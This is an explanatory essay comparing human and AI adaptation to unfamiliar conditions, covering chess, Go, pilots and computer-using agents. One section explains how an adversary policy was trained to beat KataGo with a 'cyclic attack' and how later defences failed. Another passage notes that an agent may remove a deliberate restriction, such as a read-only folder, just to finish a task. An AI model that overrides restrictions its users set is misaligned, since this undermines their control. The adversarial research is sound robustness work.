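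There seems to be no clean comparison showing how many rating points masters lose in Chess960. A rating reflects results against other players, so if everyone became equally worse in Chess960, nobody's rating would fall. Standard chess and Chess960 also attract different players, and the choice of opponents can change a rating considerably. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that earned a rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess but 2299 when it played mostly against other programs.

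Laboratory work doesn't fill the gap either. In *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) had some players choose moves in random positions, but mainly studied what they remembered of their own thinking. The 30 players were divided by skill and by three playing conditions, an average of five per group. A clean test would have the same people play both games against the same opponents, who would have to be equally strong in both.

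### A chess network in unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a similar test on a neural network in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million adjustable numbers on about 525 million positions from ordinary games, each paired with the move preferred by Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that searches through possible continuations. The network takes in the current position and outputs a move without searching, and nothing in the program prevents that move from being illegal.

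Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. They could then use positions like these as unfamiliar tests, along with the shuffled starts of Chess960 and invented boards with up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
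|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles of a kind removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network nearly always made legal moves. Even on the boards crowded with knights, nine out of ten were legal. The quality of its moves declined much more than their legality, though the drop from 56.3% to 22.7% on the Chess960 starting positions overstates the decline.

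Agreement with an engine is a good measure when only one move is good, as in puzzles. The network did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on the ordinary ones. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good, so a strong player could disagree with Stockfish's first choice most of the time and lose nothing. Even on ordinary positions, complete agreement is not a realistic target. Mészáros and colleagues tested a newer version of Stockfish on 100 ordinary positions, and it matched the older version's stored answers on only 63.

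The top-ten figure, by contrast, makes the network look better than it is. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, so there are at most 20 legal moves, or 12 if we ignore one-square pawn moves, which are rarely chosen. A player who picked one of those 12 at random would choose one of the engine's top ten moves about 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is only slightly better than chance. The same player would match the engine's first choice about 8% of the time and one of its top three 25% of the time. The network's figures were 22.7% and 52.2%, so its moves were much better than random ones.

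In 72% of the 959 shuffled starts, the network pushed either the d-pawn, which stands in front of the queen's usual square, or the c-pawn beside it. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 28% of the starts and spread the rest widely across the board. The network seems to have learned an opening heuristic that depends too little on which pieces stand behind the pawns.

Whole games confirmed that the network played worse in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues had it play 500 games of each variant against five weakened versions of Stockfish. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, falling from third place out of six to fifth. Stockfish is a suitable opponent for this comparison because it searches for moves in the same way from any starting position.

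Poor opening moves can't explain why the network did worse in Chess960. To vary the games, Mészáros and colleagues had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides in Chess960, and they began the standard games from known openings. The network therefore took over in reasonable positions. It presumably did worse because a shuffled start leads to unusual arrangements of pieces long after the opening.

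However, the network's Lichess ratings were similar in the two games, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely heavily on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the network and its human opponents get worse together. That is plausible, but the ratings can't establish it, because the network faced different opponents in each game. In standard chess, its opponents had an average rating of 1572 and only 14% of its games were against people, compared with 2041 and 57% in Chess960. It lost 35% of its games in standard chess and 63% in Chess960.

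The same network also played Horde, which changes the rules more deeply. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything instead of by checkmate. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it scored only 15% and finished behind all five versions of an engine built to play such variants. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Black's familiar pieces and the usual habit of capturing material suit the new goal. The network received only the position and had no information about that goal, whereas Frensch and Sternberg's bridge players knew about the new rule and could try to plan around it.

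An earlier result looked worse and is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues reported that a network's Lichess rating fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960, and concluded that the shift was too large for their models. But they tested only their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, and its ratings came from games against whichever programs happened to play it.

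### Athletes and deceptive movements

In sport, an opponent can mislead a player on purpose. A rugby player running at a defender may lean one way and then go the other. *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement* (Jackson, Warren and Abernethy, 2006) reports an experiment in which skilled and novice rugby players watched video clips of runners changing direction, some with such a feint, and predicted which way each runner would go. The feints misled the novices but not the skilled players. Yet both groups felt more confident about the clips with a feint, so the skilled players' accuracy did not come from a feeling that something was wrong.

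Brault, Bideau and colleagues studied the same manoeuvre in virtual reality in *Detecting deception in movement* (2012). Novices reacted early, to movements that are easy to fake. Skilled defenders waited longer, which helps because a runner can exaggerate the movement of the head or shoulders, but the path of the whole body shows the true direction.

These results fit the chess findings, in which stronger players were less prone to fixation. But skilled rugby players meet feints in every match, and recognising them is part of the skill, so the studies don't test these players in unfamiliar conditions. They show that practice protects people against the deceptions it included, but not how the same players would cope with a trick they had never faced.

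Researchers first tried the equivalent on simulated athletes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained opponents specifically to beat simulated humanoid players, and succeeded. But the humanoids were below human level, so they may have lost because they were not very good. To test whether great skill would protect a program, researchers needed one that was far better than any person.

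### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, trying to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

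Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, entirely on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could also check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again, the adversary found what they call the cyclic attack.

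In a cyclic attack, the adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points beside it. A careful human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when it can no longer save the ring.

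The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with enough search to take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by leading it into positions that KataGo misjudges.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. A person can carry out the attack because it is a plan rather than an exact sequence of moves. The attacker does not need to calculate better than KataGo, because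 KataGo doesn't defend the ring while there is still time.

In the terms used for people, this is a reversal, because KataGo is far ahead of amateurs in ordinary games but far behind them against this opponent. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo did not work well on a much earlier version, and an attack on the earlier version did not work well on the latest. Each stage of training seemed to have its own weaknesses, so the reversal doesn't mean that more training always creates more of them.

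### How well have the defences worked?

From December 2022, KataGo's developers gave it practice against the attack by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from cyclic positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games with a slightly different cyclic attack, even though KataGo again had enough search to be superhuman.

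Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined newer versions of KataGo that had been trained on many more cyclic positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use, in case that type of network was the source of the fault. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might evaluate a group's safety locally and fail on large rings.

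| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained cyclic attack |
|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three win rates are for defenders that examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. The defences made attacks harder. One attack on the program from the nine rounds won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, none of the three defences stopped every attack, and the successful attacks were usually new forms of the same idea. The variations look minor to a person, and a short explanation is enough to teach a novice to defend against them. The programs learned to handle the examples they had practised without learning what those examples have in common.

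Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself never meets an opponent who plays badly in general but well in one kind of position. The newest version of KataGo they tested is from May 2024, so the results don't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

The comparison with people is limited because the adversary learned from a huge number of games against an opponent that never changed, and nobody can practise like that against a human player. Human experts may have comparable blind spots that no one has had the means to find. But people who are told about the cyclic attack can defend against it straight away, while KataGo needed new training for each variation.

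### Games with unstated rules

All these experiments start from a game the performer already knows. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses games that are new to the player and come without instructions. The player has to learn by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that stumbles on a solution after many attempts scores low.

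When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the strongest AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a run that ARC Prize verified. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

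These scores measure something different from the chess and bridge results because the model had not already mastered an original version of each game. We therefore can't calculate an adaptation gap, and there are no habits from an original version to interfere. A model could explore a new game very well and still overlook a change in one it knows. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also differ, so results on unfamiliar games depend partly on how the test is set up.

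## Unannounced changes in the middle of a task

Frensch and Sternberg's bridge players knew about the new rule before they started playing, but people at work often get no warning of a change. Something their usual method depends on can stop being true in the middle of a task. They then have to notice the problem, work out what it is and find another way to reach the same goal.

Flight simulators are a good place to study unannounced changes because researchers can surprise experienced pilots with an emergency without endangering anyone. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) definition that counts events as unexpected if they "surprise the pilot by violating expectations", so an engine failure can be unexpected even for a pilot who has practised handling them for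 twenty years.

### Emergencies that don't arrive on schedule

In 2013, the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists the emergencies they used: a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, can push an aircraft down when it has little height to spare. An engine failure on take-off makes the aircraft swing to one side and leaves the pilot only moments to decide whether to stop or keep going.

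Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots rehearse in training. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances that differed from the usual exercises, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

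Casner's explanation is that in most drills people "know exactly what's coming and when". A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall can practise the response without having to recognise the stall or work out what response it calls for. Geven adds that people have to learn this kind of recognition. A perfect score in the drill can't distinguish pilots who recognise a stall from pilots who remember what comes next, just as Geirhos and colleagues' training pictures of stars and moons couldn't distinguish a rule about shape from one about location.

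The experiment does not isolate the effect of surprise, because Casner and colleagues changed the circumstances of each emergency as well as its timing. Some of the errors may have come from the less familiar circumstances. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, also point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised.

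### One stall, presented twice

Landman and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. They put 20 airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Some pilots had the warning the first time and others the second.

Before either test, the pilots heard a briefing on the FAA's recovery procedure and practised recovering from eight unusual situations, including four stalls. They repeated the last stall until they got it right, which took two or three attempts on average.

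For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that the aircraft would stall as they crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they misled the pilots by saying that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement. They asked each pilot to climb above a landmark and pay attention to how the climb felt. Shortly before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale next to the throttle, so that the pilot looked away from the instruments. At that moment, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the simulator adjusted the trim, a setting that holds the nose up or down, so that the nose tended to rise.

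Landman and colleagues checked four steps taken from the FAA procedure.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, and for long enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
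| Used the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Pilots completed an average of 2.3 of the four steps when they expected the stall and one when they didn't. Nobody completed more steps when surprised, and six pilots completed the same number both times. One of the others had followed every step when expecting the stall. When surprised, this pilot reacted late to the stall warning and pushed the nose fully down while turning the controls hard to one side to lift a dropping wing, although the procedure calls for lowering the nose first.

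Even so, all 20 pilots recovered from both stalls without coming near a critical safety limit, and they lost only about 190 feet more altitude when surprised. Scoring only whether they recovered would have shown no drop in performance. But surprise made them worse at following a procedure that leaves a margin for more difficult cases.

The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0. Some of that delay must have come from looking away, since the experiment combined a false expectation with a distraction. But the distraction explains a late response better than it explains a wrong first step, and the largest drop was in the number of pilots who correctly began by pushing the nose down.

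The result is harder to interpret as evidence about expertise. Even with a warning, the pilots missed more than 40% of the steps, so they were experienced at flying but had not mastered this procedure. Landman and colleagues accept that full mastery might have protected the pilots. The experiment also had no group of beginners, so it can't show whether surprise harms experts more or less than other people.

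A 2018 literature review for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a study that comes closer to that question. In 2005, Janeen Kochan tested how people handled unexpected aerodynamic events in a Learjet that served as an in-flight simulator. Greater knowledge of flying had no statistically significant effect. Good judgement, meaning skill at using what one knows to predict the consequences of an event, did help, even among people who knew less. These results don't support the idea that expertise itself makes pilots rigid, though they don't prove that knowledge of flying makes no difference. They fit Hatano and Inagaki's view that people with similar knowledge can differ in how well they reason from it.

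### Surprise as a change of frame

Landman and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a frame, the pilot's current understanding of the situation. A frame comes with expectations and with procedures for that kind of situation. As long as events roughly match the expectations, the pilot can interpret them quickly and with little effort. When a mismatch is large enough, the pilot is surprised and has to replace the frame with a better one, which psychologists call reframing.

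Reframing is slow because it takes deliberate reasoning, and it can fail in several ways. The pilot may stay confused, lose any overall understanding and react to one signal after another, or switch to another wrong frame. The narrative review of pilot surprise notes that people under stress may adopt a frame that only partly fits because recent experience makes it easy to remember. This is similar to fixation, except that a description of the situation comes to mind too easily, instead of a solution.

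On this account, the pilots who expected a stall had worked out the right frame beforehand, including the recovery procedure. The surprised pilots were expecting an illusion, a frame in which odd sensations of movement are normal, and had to abandon that frame before the stall procedure could help them. One pilot reported having had a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch.

Surprise in this sense is different from startle, which is a bodily reaction to a sudden, intense event such as a bang or a flash. Someone who watches a balloon being pricked may flinch at the noise even though they expected it. A pilot whose main display quietly goes blank may be surprised without being startled. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, the average rating of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10 when the stall came without warning. Startle rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3, and anxiety did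 not rise significantly. The stall was therefore mainly surprising, but startle could have caused some of the pilots' difficulty.

Other evidence fits the frame account less well. Landman and colleagues asked the pilots whether they had known immediately how to respond. Their average confusion scores, out of 10, were 2.8 for the expected stall and 3.5 for the surprise one. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If the pilots had struggled to replace one frame with another, they should have reported more confusion. Perhaps they quickly recognised the stall but remembered the procedure incompletely. They may also have forgotten a moment of doubt, because they gave these ratings only after both tests.

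In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) looked for the mental effort that reframing should require. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a main display that went blank. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks would suggest that the event was using up mental capacity. Each extra point of startle on a five-point scale slowed the pilots by 49 milliseconds, but surprise had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for startle and differences between the scenarios.

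They suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing. The clicking task is also an indirect measure, because a pilot could click quickly and still misunderstand what the aircraft was doing. Still, the result weakens the claim that surprise always takes a lot of mental capacity. The frame account remains a good description of what the pilots said and of why a warning helped them, but the evidence for a separate, effortful switch between frames is weak.

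Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less on the clicking task, with a correlation of about −0.60. Older pilots also slowed down less, and the correlation was almost identical, so it isn't clear how much of this comes from flying experience.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

The closest AI counterpart is the experiment by Singh and colleagues on agents that type commands into a computer. An agent's expectations come from training, which makes them harder to see than the false expectations that researchers gave participants in the pilot study. Singh and colleagues therefore first had to identify the assumptions that a successful attempt depended on.

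They automated this with GPT-5.5. The model attempts each task several times, and tasks it never solves are dropped. GPT-5.5 then examines the attempts and lists conditions that they relied on but the instructions don't guarantee, such as an installed version of a program or the way a tool behaves. It chooses one and changes the computer so that the condition no longer holds. The change can affect what the agent sees, which actions are available, what the system permits or how it responds.

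Singh and colleagues give the example of a folder that becomes read-only. Suppose an agent has to summarise some records and save the summary in a folder called "workspace". In the original task, the agent saves the summary with a single command. The instructions don't guarantee that the folder accepts new files, but it always has. After the change, the same command produces an error. An agent that adapts will read the error, check the folder's permissions, restore write access and save the summary. One that doesn't may keep repeating the command or give up.

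A random change might make the task impossible or make no difference. Singh and colleagues therefore kept an altered task only if the original solution failed on it and an adapted one succeeded. GPT-5.5 also had to solve the altered task at least once, and a check of its successful attempts had to confirm that it had dealt with the change without cheating.

These checks make the tasks fair in the sense that all of them are solvable. But GPT-5.5 built and selected the tasks, and was later one of the models tested on them. This could have helped it, because the tasks exclude any change it never overcame, but could also have hurt it, because the changes target its own solutions. The problem affects comparisons among the other six models less.

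### How much did the agents lose?

Each of the seven models made five attempts at every task. On the largest set, with 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% on the originals to 53.4% on the altered versions. It fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second set and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third.

The size of these drops depends on which changes the test included. Singh and colleagues deliberately mixed changes that made a task slightly harder for a weak model with changes that made it much harder, so the averages don't estimate how often a change in real software would make an agent fail. Comparing models that faced the same changes is more informative, as in these results on the largest set.

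| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% |

The four best models on the original tasks are also the four best on the altered versions, so original scores clearly have some predictive value. Among those four, though, they predict very little. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored within a point of one another on the altered tasks, although their original scores were almost eight points apart. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than two of them on the original tasks but more than 12 points lower than both on the altered ones.

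Singh and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned between commands, which shows how reliable these reversals are. GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.5% on the altered tasks with low reasoning effort and 61.9% with high effort, the setting in the table. Kimi-2.6 scored 65.5% with no reasoning, so its lead over GPT-5.4-mini doesn't depend on a favourable setting. The other reversal, in which GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Grok-4.20 and ended behind it, is less certain. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's results at medium effort, but at high effort it scored 35.3% on the altered tasks, almost the same as Grok-4.20.

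As with the altered puzzles, more reasoning didn't always help. Kimi-2.6 scored highest on the altered tasks at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

Newer models have since superseded these, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do. The method can still produce new tests as models improve. Singh and colleagues cite several other tests from 2026 that disturb an agent's tools, files or working conditions. In most of those, the researchers chose the kinds of disturbance in advance, so a change may not affect how a particular agent solves the task.

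### What a warning is worth

Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with one addition to the instructions, a statement of exactly what had changed, with no advice on how to respond. They measured the benefit as the share of the adaptation gap that the statement closed. For instance, if a model's score fell from 80% to 50% after the change but rose to 71% with the statement, it would have regained 21 of the 30 points, or 70%.

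The actual average was 71.7%, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and reconsider a plan already under way. The remaining 28% or so came from tasks that stayed harder even when the agent knew what had changed.

This part of the experiment is the closest match to the pilot study. Landman and colleagues compared how pilots handled a stall they knew about with how they handled the same stall unannounced. The study didn't include a flight in which nothing went wrong, so its result measures the value of a warning, not an adaptation gap. A warning raised the share of pilots who completed each step by 25 to 50 percentage points, and it raised the share of tasks the agents finished by roughly 22 points on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts steps in a procedure and the other counts finished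 tasks. But both pilots and agents did much better with a warning, so lack of ability can't explain the whole failure.

### Where the agents got stuck

A warning removes several difficulties at once, so we can't tell from its benefit which one caused the agents to fail. To find out, Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5-based judge review each attempt at the altered tasks turn by turn. The judge recorded whether the agent encountered the changed part of the system, whether evidence of the change appeared, and whether the agent recognised that something was different, diagnosed the cause and revised its approach.

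In the folder example, the evidence is the error message. An agent recognises the change when it treats the error as a sign that the folder is not behaving as expected, rather than as a mistake in its own command. It diagnoses the change when it finds that the folder is read-only, and revises its approach when it stops trying to save the old way and deals with the permissions.

| Share of attempts on altered tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
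|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised the change equally often. GPT-5.5 then almost always found the cause and changed its approach. Grok-4.20 failed to find the cause in about three in ten of the attempts where it had recognised the change, and more attempts failed at each later step. Some of this gap is due to general ability, since Grok-4.20 also failed 28% of the original tasks, but that alone can't explain how often it recognised a problem without finding the cause.

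Singh and colleagues conclude that recognition doesn't explain the difference between models, and for these two that is right. But recognition can still be hard. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, failed about 25% of the altered tasks and never recognised the change in about 19% of its attempts, so missing the change was probably its main remaining weakness.

The models that adapted well, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, took between 1.4 and 2.2 more turns on the altered tasks than on the originals, while the three weakest models added less than one. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed. The judge was based on GPT-5.5, so it may have interpreted GPT-5.5's reasoning more easily and credited that model with more diagnoses.

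### Pilots and agents, stage by stage

Noticing a change depends partly on where attention is directed. The pilots were looking at a sickness scale when the stall began, and they took twice as long to respond. An agent, by contrast, gets new information mainly from the output of its own commands, so it won't find out that a folder is read-only until it tries to use or inspect it. In the test, agents ran into the change in more than nine in ten attempts, so they rarely lacked a chance to notice it.

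The next stage is recognising that the situation is no longer the usual one, and there are figures on this for agents but not for pilots. Landman and colleagues didn't record when each pilot realised that the aircraft was stalling. The low confusion ratings suggest that most realised quickly, helped by a warning device that shakes the control column. Casner and colleagues suspected that recognition was the weak point in their experiment, where the emergencies took less familiar forms. An error message is more like those emergencies than like a shaking control column, because many ordinary mistakes also produce error messages.

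The two tasks differ most in diagnosis. A pilot can recover from a stall without knowing its cause, because lowering the nose works in every case. None of the 20 pilots noticed that the simulator had moved the trim, yet all of them recovered. The agents had no such general remedy. An agent that couldn't save a file had to find out whether the folder, the command or the disk was at fault, since each needs a different repair. Grok-4.20's largest loss came in diagnosis, which the stall experiment hardly tested.

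To revise their plan, the pilots had to drop it and recall another that they had practised that same day. Their errors were skipping steps and doing them in the wrong order. The agents had to work out a new plan. The stall experiment therefore tests whether pilots can carry out a known procedure when the timing is bad, while the agents' task is closer to a test of adaptive expertise. An equipment failure that no checklist covers would be a better human comparison for the agents' task.

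A revision can also finish the task and still be a bad one. A pilot in a stall should do whatever brings the aircraft back under control, but an agent that restores write access to a read-only folder may be overriding someone's deliberate decision. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule it should have followed, so a high score on the altered tasks doesn't show that the agent knew which obstacles it was allowed to remove.

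## Transfer to other fields and to tasks without clear feedback

The pilots and agents in those experiments stayed in their own line of work, and a warning restored much of the performance they had lost to surprise. People in a different field can draw only on what they learned elsewhere, and they have to notice that it applies, so knowing that the situation is new isn't enough.

### The tumour and the fortress

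The best-known test of transfer uses a medical puzzle in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour along with the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave students a military story with a matching solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but all the roads to it have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In one experiment, students could look back at the story while they worked and were told that it might help. Of these students, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of students who had read no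 story.

Another experiment tested whether students would think of the fortress story by themselves. They memorised it along with two irrelevant stories, supposedly as a test of memory, and then tackled the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who got a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution (92%), compared with three of the 15 who got no hint (20%). Two of those three gave incomplete answers and had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unaided. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

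These groups were small, and the result was less extreme when Gick and Holyoak dropped the irrelevant stories. Of 37 students, 43% found the solution before any hint, and the total rose to 76% after one. According to Pedone (2001), about 10% of people in such experiments typically solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. By these figures, more than two-thirds of the story's benefit depended on a hint. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

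The hint didn't explain how the story applied, but most students could work that out once they knew to look for a connection. Their main difficulty was noticing that there was one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people make such connections much less often when the two problems come from different fields and don't look alike.

A story can also transfer the wrong idea. In another experiment, students had to invent their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which would affect tumour and healthy tissue equally. Only three of the other 21 students suggested this. (The instructions asked for every idea, even ones the students later rejected, so some may have known it wouldn't work.)

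### How far is far transfer?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how common far transfer is, partly because they had no agreed way to judge how far apart two tasks are. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, proposed judging the distance on several scales. Six describe the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose (such as schoolwork or play), whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task (such as written or hands-on). Others describe what should transfer. A general principle may apply more widely than a specific procedure, and using a method on request demands less than recognising that a problem calls for it.

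The fortress and tumour problems are close together on most of these scales. The field changed from warfare to medicine, and the purpose changed from a memory test to solving a problem, but students did both tasks on paper in the same session. If so many of them still missed the connection, transfer is unlikely to be common when the setting and the form of the task also differ and several years have passed.

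Some training programmes nevertheless promise broad benefits, such as chess lessons making children better at mathematics. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The average benefits were small to moderate, and smaller in better-designed studies, such as those that gave the comparison group another activity. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and found no far transfer after correcting for placebo effects and unpublished results.

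These studies mostly tested people who had taken a course, not masters. Chess masters and professional musicians tend to score above average on intelligence tests, but these averages can't show whether practice made any difference, because people who score well may be more likely to take up these activities and persist with them.

### Specialists outside their specialty

Studies of experienced professionals test transfer more directly. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects several. In a 1998 study by Nodine and Krupinski, radiologists were no better than other people at searching ordinary pictures, such as those in the *Where's Waldo?* books. Rikers and colleagues found in 2002 that neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases.

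The radiologists did about as well as people without their training. Knowing what a tumour looks like on a scan didn't help them find a man in a striped shirt, but it didn't get in the way either. In Luchins's jug experiment, by contrast, people who had practised did worse than people who hadn't.

The evidence from surgeons is less clear. In a 2007 study that Kilov describes, earlier practice on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery predicted how well surgeons did on it, but years of surgical practice and the number of keyhole operations they had performed did not. Kilov takes this as evidence that surgical skill is highly specific. But another study from the same year found that performance on a simulator poorly predicted performance in the operating theatre, so the simulator may not test the skills that surgeons use there.

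Kilov suggests that expertise becomes narrow because demanding tasks leave less room for error. Magnus Carlsen could beat an ordinary chess player with any opening, but only a few openings would work against an equally strong opponent. As the standard rises, what experts learn has to fit their own tasks more closely, which makes it less useful for other tasks.

Kilov also cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues, in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. If the experts did worse overall, this would be a rare case in which expertise itself was a handicap. Whether they did is unclear from Kilov's summary, which describes the bridge experiment in much the same way, even though the experts in that experiment still did better than the novices. Kilov's description of the chess experiments also reverses the effect of skill.

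Noticing the right analogy doesn't guarantee success either. Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to solve a problem about garden plants, then gave them similar problems, such as one about arranging a marching band. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a band has one musician left over when it forms rows of three or four, but none when it forms rows of five. Its size must be one more than a multiple of 12, the smallest number divisible by both three and four. That allows 13, 25 or 37, for example, and of these only 25 is divisible by five. According to Kilov, even when students knew exactly which numbers in the two problems corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded. They still had to adapt the procedure, which takes some knowledge of why it works.

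### When does experience produce skill?

People lose an advantage when they move to a new field, but in some fields even long experience doesn't produce much advantage. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for documenting errors in expert judgement, and Klein for studying experts who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

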